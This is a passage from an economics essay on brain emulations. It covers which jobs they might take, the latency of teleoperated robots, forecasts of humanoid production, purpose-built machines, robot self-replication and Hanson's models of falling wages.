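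Purely digital jobs also involve local knowledge, which an emulation in a data centre would have to learn from colleagues by video. Copying helps large employers most. An insurer with a thousand similar posts could have one emulation spend six months learning how the company works and then copy it, while a small firm with one bookkeeper would pay for the same six months to fill one job. Where no emulation had been trained in a trade, Hanson expected lenders to finance copies to learn it. The need for training would slow displacement but wouldn't prevent it.

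Clients also have to trust the worker. Hanson thought that copies might have an advantage in fields such as contract law, because a large group of identical lawyers can build a reputation together. A client who was happy with one would know what to expect from the next. The copies' lack of variety could be a weakness in creative work, and if one made an error, the others would probably make it too. Some clients will prefer to meet a person. Tech.co's *Remote Jobs Are the Most at Risk From AI, Experts Claim* reports that the Oxford professors Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expect remote tasks to be the easiest for AI to take over, while conversations in person keep their value. An emulation would be better at conversation than most software, but clients would still have to talk to it through a screen.

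Licensing could be a bigger obstacle, since law and school teaching are among the most remote-capable occupations and usually require a licence. No licensing body has rules for a copy of a licensed lawyer. Firms could have a human lawyer check and sign the work, as partners do for junior staff. But they could then use only as much emulated work as their human lawyers had time to check, however cheap the emulations were. Programming and much office administration need no licence, so they would probably change first.

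### What happens to the people who work with their hands?

During this stage, most physical workers would become more valuable. In the production function, the hourly pay of physical labour is proportional to (Y/N)^(1/σ). With an elasticity of one half and unlimited digital labour, Y/N rises to 1.59 times today's level and pay to 1.59², or about 2.5, times today's level. In this extreme case, pay stays that high even if displaced office workers take physical jobs, because output grows in proportion to the number of physical workers.

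If digital labour only doubles, physical pay rises by 51 percent when nobody changes jobs and by 32 percent when half of today's digital workers move into physical work. The formula ignores land, buildings and machinery, so the actual gains would be smaller. But a displaced accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so electricians' pay would stay high for longer.

Some workers could lose out even if the average worker did not. Office cleaners, canteen cooks and drivers who take commuters to work serve people with desk jobs, and an emulation in a data centre needs none of them. A janitor could still lose her job because the programmers' office has closed, even if no emulation can do her work. Builders, nurses and repair workers are less exposed because their customers need them wherever the digital work happens.

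Higher pay would also increase the incentive to build robotic bodies. If the cost of a construction worker rose from $30 to $75 an hour, a company could spend up to $75 an hour on a robot and the emulation controlling it before a human became cheaper.

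## How soon would robotic bodies follow?

If good robots were already on sale, emulations could probably start controlling them within a year or so of starting desk work. Most of the connecting software would already exist, because an emulation doing desk work needs a simulated body anyway. Whether the robots will be good enough is harder to predict. Factories now make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but few of them do useful paid work. But an emulation of a trained worker is unlikely before the late 2040s, so robot makers probably have at least two decades to improve their robots.

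### Connecting a brain to a machine

A robot's sensors produce numbers, while a brain expects nerve impulses, so software has to translate in both directions many times a second.

Camera images go through the same artificial retina that the desk worker uses, which turns them into impulses on the million or so fibres of each optic nerve. Motion sensors replace the inner ear. A robot measures each joint's angle directly, but a brain learns it from stretch sensors in the muscles. The software therefore calculates how long each muscle would be at that angle and how fast it would be stretching, and sends the matching impulses.

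Touch is harder because software can't supply information that a robot hand's sensors don't collect. About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the skin of one human hand, and robot hands have far fewer sensors.

Signals to the muscles normally pass through the spinal cord, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. Programmers would have to add a generic spinal cord, then convert the pull of each simulated muscle into a turning force for the robot's motors:

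torque at a joint = F₁r₁ + F₂r₂ + …

F is a muscle's force and r is its distance from the joint's axis, with a minus sign for muscles that pull the other way. If the biceps pulls with 200 newtons at 4 centimetres and the triceps with 100 newtons at 2.5 centimetres, the elbow motor has to supply 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 newton-metres.

The emulation then has to relearn how to move. A brain predicts what its arm will do from a lifetime of using that arm, and a robot's arm has a different weight and lag. An emulated cleaner would knock things over at first. She could practise in simulation, and copies made afterwards would start with her skill, at least on the same model of robot. An emulation without plasticity could not adapt, so engineers would have to tune the robot's software to suit it.

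A quicker way would also be possible, in which the emulation keeps its simulated body and the robot copies that body's movements, much as robots today copy an operator in a headset and gloves. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* reports that some robots presented as autonomous have relied on human help or remote control. An emulation could take over the operator's job with almost no new science. But it would be as clumsy as the operator, because it would use the same robot hands.

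### Why the brain would stay in a data centre

The 20,000 H100 chips in the central hardware estimate would draw 14 megawatts at their maximum of 700 watts each. A humanoid robot's battery holds roughly 2 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the chips for about half a second.

A robot might be able to spare 500 watts for its brain. Running an emulation on that would require a 28,000-fold cut in power, or about 15 halvings, whereas its cost needs only about 10 halvings to match a $40 wage. If power and cost fell together, the first emulation to match that wage would still draw around 14 kilowatts, and the remaining five halvings would take another 10 to 20 years. Early emulations would therefore have to control their robots remotely from a data centre.

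Distance limits this less than one might expect. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Sensor signals have to reach the data centre and commands have to come back, so the longest usable cable is

d = 200,000 × (T − E) / 2 kilometres,

where T is the delay the work can tolerate and E is the time taken by cameras, network equipment and motors, both in seconds. Suppose E is 0.03. If T is 0.1, Hanson's figure for human reaction time, the cable can be 7,000 kilometres long. If T is 0.2, which is closer to how long people take to react to something they see, it can be 17,000.

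Those delays come on top of the brain's own thinking time, so the robot would react more slowly than a person. A stricter limit would require it to react as fast as a person. Signals take roughly 0.02 seconds to travel between brain and hand, or 0.04 seconds for the round trip. An emulation has no real nerves, so the network could use that time instead. That leaves 0.01 seconds for the cable, enough for a distance of 1,000 kilometres. A data centre in Frankfurt could therefore run robot cleaners in Paris that react as fast as people.

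Some corrections have to happen faster. The human spinal cord responds to a sudden muscle stretch in about 0.03 seconds without waiting for the brain, and the robot would need its own controller for balance and similar reflexes. The controller would also have to stop the robot safely if the connection failed.

Hanson gave a different limit in 1994, writing that separating brain from body would not be economical at distances where communication cost too much relative to brain hardware. Early on, the hardware would be very expensive and a video link would cost almost nothing, so separation would be economical nearly everywhere with a good connection. Once the hardware was small and cheap, separation would stop being economical, first in remote places such as deep mines and ships at sea.

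Teleoperation also makes better use of the hardware. When one robot has to recharge, the emulation can switch to another instead of waiting.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Humanoid robot production is growing fast, though estimates of it differ widely. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations worldwide in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2026), while the research firm Omdia's figure for that year was just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). For the first half of 2026, the lowest estimate is 19,100 worldwide (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026), while an industry body's figure is more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, China Economic Net, 2026).

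Most of these robots are not replacing workers. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that just over 22,000 were shipped in the first half of the year, more than 60 percent of them for entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, about 4,000 robots in total. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from venues such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

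The cheapest models are also poor evidence about robotic labour. One Chinese robot costs less than $1,600, but its makers designed it for conversation and moving around, not for industrial or service tasks. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* gives a starting price of about $3,000 for another personal robot. A study quoted in Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* puts the price of a system for factory work at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna (roughly $105,000 to $235,000) and forecasts a fall to around $60,000 by the end of the decade.

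Videos of robots dancing or doing somersaults are weak evidence that the robots can work a shift. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes the Optimus robot, has complained that many demonstrations are scripted routines. Results from real workplaces are more useful, though they cover only a few narrow tasks.

| Robot | Work | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, at a BMW plant | Loading sheet-metal parts | 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, over 11 months |
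| Digit, made by Agility | Moving containers in a warehouse | 98 percent success |
| Xiaomi's robot, at its car plant | Feeding nuts to an assembly station | 98 percent success, against about 99 for people |

The Figure robot did the same task throughout, in an area prepared for it. It loaded one part every 50 seconds, but BMW's figures don't include a human pace for comparison. Digit comes closest to doing ordinary paid work. Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites.

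The success rate of Xiaomi's robot rose from 90.2 to 98 percent in four months. CHIP's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) points out that, at one attempt every 76 seconds, this still means almost eight failures in an eight-hour shift, or about one an hour. If a person needed three minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after up to 20 robots, so even this failure rate might be acceptable. The robot does much worse in unfamiliar situations, where its success rate rose from almost 37 percent to just over 63, according to Леви's Kommersant column *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*.

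Good data on breakdowns are hard to find. Xiaomi doesn't disclose how long its robots run between failures. Tesla has started production on a line designed for a million robots a year, but doesn't expect to deliver any to outside customers until around the end of 2027. Musk said the company must make sure before then that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

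The Optimus robots already in Tesla's factories work in closely supervised areas and are programmed for specific tasks, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

### Bad bodies or bad brains?

An emulation would bring a human mind to the robot, so it would fix some of these problems but not others. An emulated factory worker would know what to do if a part arrived at an odd angle, but she couldn't stop a finger joint from wearing out.

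Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether robots are limited more by their brains or their bodies. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, their debate about when AI could sustain itself without people, Cotra leans towards thinking that robots mainly lack good brains. Lee answers that no robot's hands come close to human hands, and that a prototype that needs repairs after a few days is far from a body that works for decades.

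Emulations could make many existing robots useful almost at once if Cotra is right, but would have to wait for better machines if Lee is. Tesla lists AI, mechanical design and reliability as unsolved problems, which supports both views.

Operating robots remotely is a fairly direct test of whether their bodies are good enough for an emulation, because a human brain is already in control. If a skilled operator with a good connection can't clean a hotel room through a robot, an emulation probably couldn't either. Poor touch feedback makes the operator's job harder, but an emulation using the same sensors would have the same problem. Robot makers could run this test now, decades before anyone has an emulation.

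### How long would it take to build enough?

Even good robots would have to exist in very large numbers to replace much physical labour. In the United States, 63 percent of jobs can't be done from home. If the same share held for the world's more than three billion workers, about two billion of them would be physical workers. The true number is probably higher, since poorer countries have fewer desk jobs. One robot for every ten of those two billion workers would be 200 million robots.

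Counterpoint expects shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026. If output doubled every year from there, total production by the end of year n after 2026 would be

50,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

Cumulative production would reach 205 million robots in 2037. Factories would make about 102 million of them that year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. If each robot lasted five years, owners would already have scrapped about 6 million, and the number in use would not pass 200 million until 2038.

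American output of military aircraft doubled every year on average between 1940 and 1944, from about 6,000 to 96,000. But the government was paying, car makers converted whole plants to the work, and growth had nearly stopped by the last year. That was four doublings, and the robot calculation requires twelve in a row. Cars are probably a better comparison, because their sales depended on private buyers. American car output rose from about 4,000 in 1900 to 1.9 million in 1920, an average of 36 percent a year.

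The table assumes that robots last five years.

| Annual growth from 2026 | Comparison | 20 million working robots | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 percent | Roughly the growth expected for 2026 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 100 percent | American wartime aircraft | 2034 | 2038 |
| 75 percent | Roughly what analysts forecast to 2030 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 50 percent | Slightly faster than American cars, 1900–1910 | 2039 | 2045 |
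| 36 percent | American cars, 1900–1920 | 2042 | 2050 |

TechNode gives an analysts' forecast of 500,000 robots a year by 2030, and IDC (2026), a market research firm, gives a similar figure of just over 510,000. Tesla's target of a million robots a year in 2028 is five times what the whole world would make that year if production kept doubling.

The starting figure affects the dates less than the growth rate does. If output doubles every year, the dates come a year earlier if true output in 2026 is twice the starting figure, and two or three years later if only the 18 percent of robots in factories and logistics count. A robot that can work three shifts also replaces more than one person, which could make the dates a year or two earlier at the faster growth rates.

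### What if the bodies come first?

Nearly every date in the table falls before an emulation of a trained worker is likely to exist. This is the main objection to treating robotic bodies as a separate, later stage. If those dates are right, the gap would shrink to the time needed to connect the emulations to the bodies and train them, which could be months for simple jobs.

But the table assumes that customers keep buying robots, and it is unclear why anyone would buy 200 million of them before there were minds good enough to run them. AI might learn to run them well, but then the emulated cleaner would have a cheaper competitor. Otherwise, sales might level off once theme parks and research laboratories have the robots they need.

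Suppose output levels off at a million robots a year, which Omdia expects the industry could pass by the early 2030s, and emulations then create new demand. Reaching 200 million working robots would take about 7 years if output doubled annually, or 14 if it grew like early American car production. Lee estimates it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

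The first paid physical jobs could therefore come soon after the first desk jobs, but large-scale replacement could take another decade. Without a long hardware overhang, there would be enough chips for only one to four million emulations, so production of a million robots a year would give them all bodies within four years.

Employers' demand for those bodies would depend heavily on how long they last. A $105,000 to $235,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours costs about $5 to $12 an hour. If it wore out after 600 hours, roughly a month of near-constant use, it would cost $175 to $390 an hour. Owners would usually replace a hand or a gear rather than the whole machine, but even that could cost more per hour than a cleaner's wage. Running the emulation would be an additional cost.

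Robots could take on some physical jobs earlier than others, depending on how capable their hands need to be. Moving boxes needs little sense of touch, so a robot that is useless for nursing or electrical repairs could still work in a warehouse. An emulated worker might be ready for all three jobs years before there was a robotic body suitable for all of them.

Safety rules could delay robots that already work well. A humanoid has to keep moving to stay upright, and it can fall on somebody if it loses power. Standards for ordinary industrial robots don't fully cover this, and Alliancy reports that a new international standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. Agility plans to sell a version of its Digit humanoid that can work beside people without barriers. Until regulators and insurers accept such machines, most robots will have to stay out of the homes, hospitals and building sites where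 much physical work happens.

Trade policy could make the gap longer in some countries than in others. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by the lowest count. In July the United States banned imports of some Chinese models on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. The United States might then have emulated cleaners ready to work but too few robots for them to use.

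## When would purpose-built machines replace human-shaped bodies?

Purpose-built machines already far outnumber human-shaped robots, and emulations could probably drive trucks and excavators before anyone had built a good humanoid for them. The order in step 4 is therefore doubtful for a large part of physical work. It makes more sense for jobs that today's machines can't do, in buildings designed for people. A human shape would be an advantage in those buildings until the owners rebuilt them, and rebuilding took about forty years in the closest historical precedent.

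### Why use a human shape at all?

Stairs, door handles and screwdrivers suit a body of roughly human height with two hands, so a robot with that shape could start cleaning a hotel without the owner changing anything. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note on how fast AI could expand physical production, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid for this reason. They expect large efficiency gains later, once equipment no longer has to suit human workers.

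The obstacle is the cost of refitting. One humanoid maker claims, in a profile by the research firm Sacra, that conventional robots like Amazon's need 12 to 18 months of it. (The company is selling the alternative, so the figure may be generous.)

Suppose humanoids run by emulations do a kitchen's work for $12 an hour, and a purpose-built line would do it for $4. Over 6,000 hours a year the line would save $48,000, so a $480,000 refit would pay for itself in ten years. If both hourly costs halve and the refit's price stays the same, it would take twenty years. Cheap emulations could therefore slow the move to purpose-built machines, unless they also make refits much cheaper. In 1994 Hanson similarly expected falling wages to lead uploads to use fewer computers and other productivity aids.

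### What factories did with electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners built several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to History News Network.

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883. By 1900 they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor while keeping the shafts and belts saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the change to between 1880 and 1930 and reports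 that it let industry produce more with the same capital and labour. Productivity growth sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing.

David (1990) used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. The same history fits humanoids quite well. Like the big electric motor, a humanoid in an unaltered kitchen is a new source of work in an old layout. If emulations took up physical jobs in 2060 and the same lag applied, workplaces designed around them would become normal in about 2100.

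Emulated engineers could plan the conversions cheaply, which might shorten the lag. But if owners replaced 3 percent of the remaining old buildings each year, about half would still be standing after 23 years. Homes and hospitals might never change much, since the people in them will still need stairs and door handles.

### Faster minds and smaller bodies

Employers who want faster workers might also want a different body. An emulation running at 260 times human speed in a full-sized body would experience a half-second reach as more than two minutes. Moving the arm 260 times faster would take 67,600 times the energy, since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and the hand would travel at a large fraction of the speed of sound.

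A smaller arm has less far to go. If its tip moves at speed v, an arm of length L swings through an angle θ (in radians) in a time

t = L · θ / v.

At the same speed v, a body half as long completes a movement in half the time. A body that keeps pace with a mind running s times faster than a human one should therefore be about 1.8/s metres tall. This matches the 7-millimetre worker in Hanson's 1994 essay, whose brain used 16 watts. In 2016 he described a typical worker that ran at about 1,000 times human speed, with a matching body 2 millimetres tall.

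Animals follow the same trend less steeply. *Running, hopping and trotting* reports that the natural bouncing frequency of an animal's body falls as its mass rises, whatever the species or gait. In mammals, the delay between sensing something and responding with force grows with body mass to the power 0.21, or height to the power 0.63. If that rule held far outside the size range of the mammals it came from, a body 260 times shorter would respond only about 33 times faster. A robot might do better because it uses wires instead of nerves, but nobody has built one that shows Hanson's rule holding at 7 millimetres.

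Gravity doesn't speed up with the mind, so objects would seem to fall in slow motion to small, fast workers. The table shows how long a dropped object would seem to take to fall the worker's own height. It also gives the longest fibre-optic cable that keeps a signal's round trip within a tenth of a second as the emulation experiences it, ignoring delays in the equipment.

| Mind speed | Matching height | Apparent time to fall own height | Longest cable |
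|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m | 0.6 seconds | 10,000 km |
| 5 | 36 cm | 1.4 seconds | 2,000 km |
| 260 | 7 mm | 10 seconds | 38 km |
| 1,000 | 2 mm | 19 seconds | 10 km |

The 16-watt figure depends on two assumptions that now look optimistic. One is that a brain running at human speed needs only 10¹⁵ instructions a second. If it needs 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, the lower of the recent estimates, the tiny brain would draw 5,600 watts. The other is that engineers can build nanomechanical computers, which calculate with molecule-sized moving parts. Hanson's figures require about 170,000 times as many operations per joule as an H100 chip delivers. Even at 16 watts, the body would give off roughly 10,000 times as much heat per square centimetre of skin as a person does. Hanson expected such workers to glow in air, or to live underwater to keep cool. Keeping the brain in a data centre would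 remove this heat from the body, but the data centre would have to be nearby.

Small bodies are also weak, because strength depends on the cross-section of the muscles or motors. If a person who can lift 40 kilograms were scaled down to 7 millimetres tall, they could lift 0.6 grams, and it would take more than 3,000 such workers to lift a 2-kilogram brick. These workers might be good at making small things in places built to their scale. Hanson expected communities running at a shared faster speed to become economical only as emulations became a larger part of the economy. Early emulations would run at perhaps two to five times human speed at most, which corresponds to a body 36 to 90 centimetres tall. Bodies that size would need lower shelves and would probably not be worth the trouble.

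### The machines that are already here

Industrial robots are the clearest example of purpose-built machines coming before humanoids. They have worked in factories since the 1960s. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports that a record 5 million were in operation in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Those installations were roughly forty times the year's humanoid output.

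China installed 354,000 of the industrial robots, or 59 percent. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* (2026). Outside manufacturing, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

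The IFR's definition of an industrial robot includes the words "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" (*117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). The arm is therefore fairly general. The gripper, the program and the fixtures that bring each part to the same place tie it to one task. Owners have already rebuilt workplaces that use such arms around the machine, without needing emulated minds to do it.

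But this kind of automation still leaves work for people. Worldwide there are 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and even South Korea, which has the most, has about nine employees per robot. Timothy B. Lee, in his debate with Ajeya Cotra, says that for most tasks a simpler robot can already do 90 percent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, with a person to set the box of parts beside it. An emulation in a human-shaped body could take that person's place. In such a factory, purpose-built machines come first and humanoids do the remaining work, which reverses the order of steps 3 and 4. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* points out that to replace the older machines as well, humanoids would have to match them on cycle time, energy use and maintenance cost.

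### An emulation in the driver's seat

A second reason to doubt the order is that an emulated mind may be easier to attach to a machine than to a robot body, as Katja Grace guesses in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. An excavator shows why she may be right. Its operator uses two joysticks for the main movements, which are turning the cab and moving the three joints of the digging arm. An emulated operator could sit in a simulated cab whose windows show video from cameras on the real machine. Software would send the angle of each simulated joystick to the real hydraulic valves.

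Emulations could operate trucks, cranes and forklifts that have electronic controls with hardly anything beyond what an emulated office worker already has. The operator's skill would carry over, and nobody would have to invent a robot hand. Emulations might therefore be driving these machines within months of starting desk work, though they would have to compete with self-driving software.

Operators also get out of the cab to refuel, check the brakes and chain down loads, and somebody with hands would still have to do those jobs. A site with twenty emulated drivers might keep two human helpers for years, until humanoid robots were good enough to replace them.

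### Would employers keep whole people?

Specialisation could extend to the mind. SteveG, the commenter who thought faithful copies would be only an interim phase, listed changes an employer might want. An emulated accountant would exchange data directly with the spreadsheet instead of typing on an imaginary keyboard. Two emulations would share information without simulated vocal cords and ears. An employer could simulate a dose of a performance-enhancing drug, then return the worker to its previous state. SteveG would also leave out the vagus nerve and much of the brain stem, which he thought an emulation wouldn't need without a very human-like body.

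Commenters on a 2017 blog post by Hanson discussed cutting even more. One proposed an emulation without speech for sorting satellite pictures, and an emulated helpline worker who took no offence at insults. He argued that removing any unneeded circuit would save money because processing power would be scarce.

Grace asked whether SteveG was assuming that anyone who had an emulation could also design a mind. To remove boredom, someone who knew the rules for cells and synapses well enough to copy a brain would still need to know which of some hundred trillion synapses produce boredom and what else they do. Deleting the brain stem to save computing might leave an emulation that never woke up, since damage to the upper brain stem can put a person in a coma. The saving would also be small, because the brain stem holds few of the brain's neurons.

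SteveG answered that neuroscientists would know much more by then, and would have rough wiring maps of effective and less effective workers. That might help with attention or pain. But an engineer couldn't work out which connections to change just from a difference between two groups of brains.

Trial and error needs less theory, and Grace mentioned it as a possibility. An employer could copy a worker, make a random change to the copy, test her and keep the change if she does better. If one change in a thousand helps, and testing a copy for eight hours costs $320, finding a useful change costs about $320,000, or $32 per worker across 10,000 copies. But a change that causes a breakdown after six months would pass an eight-hour test, and testing each of the thousand copies for a year instead, at $40 an hour, would cost $350 million. Many of those copies might also suffer, which could make the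 method illegal.

Better tools, memory aids and data connections don't require changing the brain, so they would probably arrive early. Grace agreed that employers would make changes like these, but compared them to adding pencils, telephones and coffee. Altering personalities should take longer, and removing whole faculties from a mind should take even longer.

The stripped-down versions might not win anyway. Hanson argued in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that human minds fit existing language, firms and law, while a new category of software starts with none of that investment. A reader of that piece asked why anyone would cut speech and higher thought when firms value both so highly. Hanson still expected the descendants of human-like software to change a lot over time.

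### How fast could machines build machines?

Rebuilding workplaces would go much faster if robots could build the robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe three phases. First, AI directs human workers, which the pair guess could raise physical output about tenfold. Robot factories then build more robot factories. Finally, molecule-sized machines do the building, and the number of machines might double in days or weeks.

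For the second phase, they estimate a first doubling time of about a year. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to 48 percent of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce enough to replace that capital. They expect cheap, capable AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less. This estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which would also have to double.

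The other estimate asks how long a humanoid takes to earn its own price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and they assume a robot would do six times as much by working day and night at the pace of a very good worker:

$100,000 / (6 × $40,000 a year) = 0.42 years, or 5 months.

The cost of quickly building new factories raises this to one or two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one year.

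The calculation assumes that minds cost almost nothing to run, which wouldn't be true of emulations at first. An emulation at $40 an hour would cost $350,000 a year to run around the clock, more than the $240,000 its robot would earn. At $4 an hour it would cost $35,000 and the calculation would hold, but getting there would take more than three halvings of computing cost, or 7 to 13 years. The calculation also assumes that pay stays at today's level as robots multiply. If the value of an hour's manual work fell to a quarter of that level, the 5 months would become 20.

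Growth could then speed up, because goods usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Take three, with a first doubling of one year. The next three doublings take half a year each and the three after that a quarter:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

All the doublings would fit into six years, however many there were. The total would be two years with one doubling per step and ten years with five. No real process could follow that series to the end. Davidson and Hadshar take their limit from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible replicator. In a later conversation, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the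 case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set.

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Solar panels and smartphones have doubled in about two years, so there are precedents for doubling every few years, but none for doubling every few weeks. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* excludes the effect of robots building robots from its estimates, because that effect would start only after factories had deployed many capable robots.

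### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree about a harder version of this, in which an AI population could keep its mines, power plants and chip factories running and growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

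Much of the gap comes from the last few percent of each job. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99 percent of the work and people to do the rest, which would be spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a repair that its machines can't do, a person has to be there to do it. He thinks such an economy would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks at around the same time, much as AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training.

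Lee's doubts come from watching simpler machines, such as Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he knows of no major technical breakthrough they still needed. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits have slowed their spread.

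Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories from textbooks. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on such work because doing so would be profitable, or AI might become good enough at experimenting to rediscover the knowledge.

Emulations would have an advantage over other AI here, because a copy of an experienced technician in Taiwan would already know which settings keep her machine running. But Lee's worry about the mine in Chile would remain, because an emulated mechanic would still need a body on site that could do the repair.

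## How fast would people lose their jobs and wages?

Once emulations cost less than human workers, pay in a trade would fall about as fast as someone could add copies. Robin Hanson expects the whole change to take less than ten years. That is plausible for desk jobs if plenty of cheap computers are available when the first emulation runs. Otherwise, pay would more likely fall over ten to twenty years as computing got cheaper, and many physical workers would earn more than they do today for part of that time.

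### One willing lawyer

Hanson's argument that wages would fall starts with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, Hanson expects her to agree as long as the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it started out in debt for its own hardware. While pay stays above that minimum, she has the same reason to agree again, so the number of lawyers keeps growing and pay keeps falling. This can happen even if other emulated lawyers refuse, because copies of one willing lawyer can fill the whole trade.

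Hanson told Gizmodo where pay would settle. As a formula, his answer is

w = c + T / (n · t) + m

Here w is hourly pay, c the hourly cost of running an emulation, T the cost of training one, n the number of trained copies, t the hours each copy works, and m the extra profit needed to bring a second competitor into the trade.

Suppose human contract lawyers earn $100 an hour. Running an emulation costs $9 an hour, training one costs $500,000, each copy works 10,000 hours, and m is $1 an hour. A single emulation would have to charge $60 an hour. Ten copies sharing the training cost could charge $15 an hour, and a thousand could charge $10.05.

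If there are 50,000 human lawyers and clients always spend the same total on contracts, pay halves each time the number of lawyers doubles. The first 50,000 copies would therefore cut pay from $100 to $50 if no human quit. At $10, clients would buy the work of 500,000 lawyers, and few humans would still want the job. As Hanson pointed out in 1994, there would be more contract lawyers than ever, but most of the original ones would be out of work.

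Scarce chips could keep pay above $10 for years. The world might be able to run one to four million emulations at first, and those 500,000 copies would take up between an eighth and a half of that capacity. Chip owners would rent to whoever paid most, so c would rise until an emulation cost nearly as much as the workers it replaced.

A monopoly that controlled every trained copy could charge $99 and still replace all 50,000 humans, while clients saved almost nothing. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their own numbers in this way, which is why his formula includes the cost of attracting a competitor.

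### How machines can raise wages and then lower them

A growth model from 2001 extends the argument to the whole economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts with the equation

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, including education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. The economy spends its output on consumption C, new capital K′ and new computers, which cost P each:

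Y = C + K′ + P · (M′ + U′)

At first, machine workers are too expensive to use, so U is zero and machines complement people. The human wage is α · Y / H, which means that anything that raises output per person, including adding ordinary computers, also raises wages.

Owning a machine worker for a year costs P · (i + d), where i is the interest rate and d the rate at which computer prices fall. (The owner loses d because the same machine will be cheaper next year.) Machine workers start to pay when

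α · Y / H = P · (i + d).

If computer prices halve every two years, d is about 0.35. With interest at 5 percent, a machine costs 40 percent of its price per year, so a machine worker can't undercut a person earning $80,000 until its hardware costs less than $200,000. After that, the machine's yearly cost sets the wage, which halves every two years, reaching $40,000 after two years and $10,000 after six. If interest rates rose to 45 percent as growth sped up, the yearly cost of a machine would double, but that would delay the fall in wages by only two years.

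Steady growth in the model is

g = (a + α · p + γ · d) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth of technology and p the growth of the human population. Hanson sets a at 1 percent, p at 1.5 percent, α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3 percent a year. After the switch, machines take over labour's part in production, so α drops to zero, γ rises to 0.27 and growth jumps to 45 percent. Output then doubles every 18 months.

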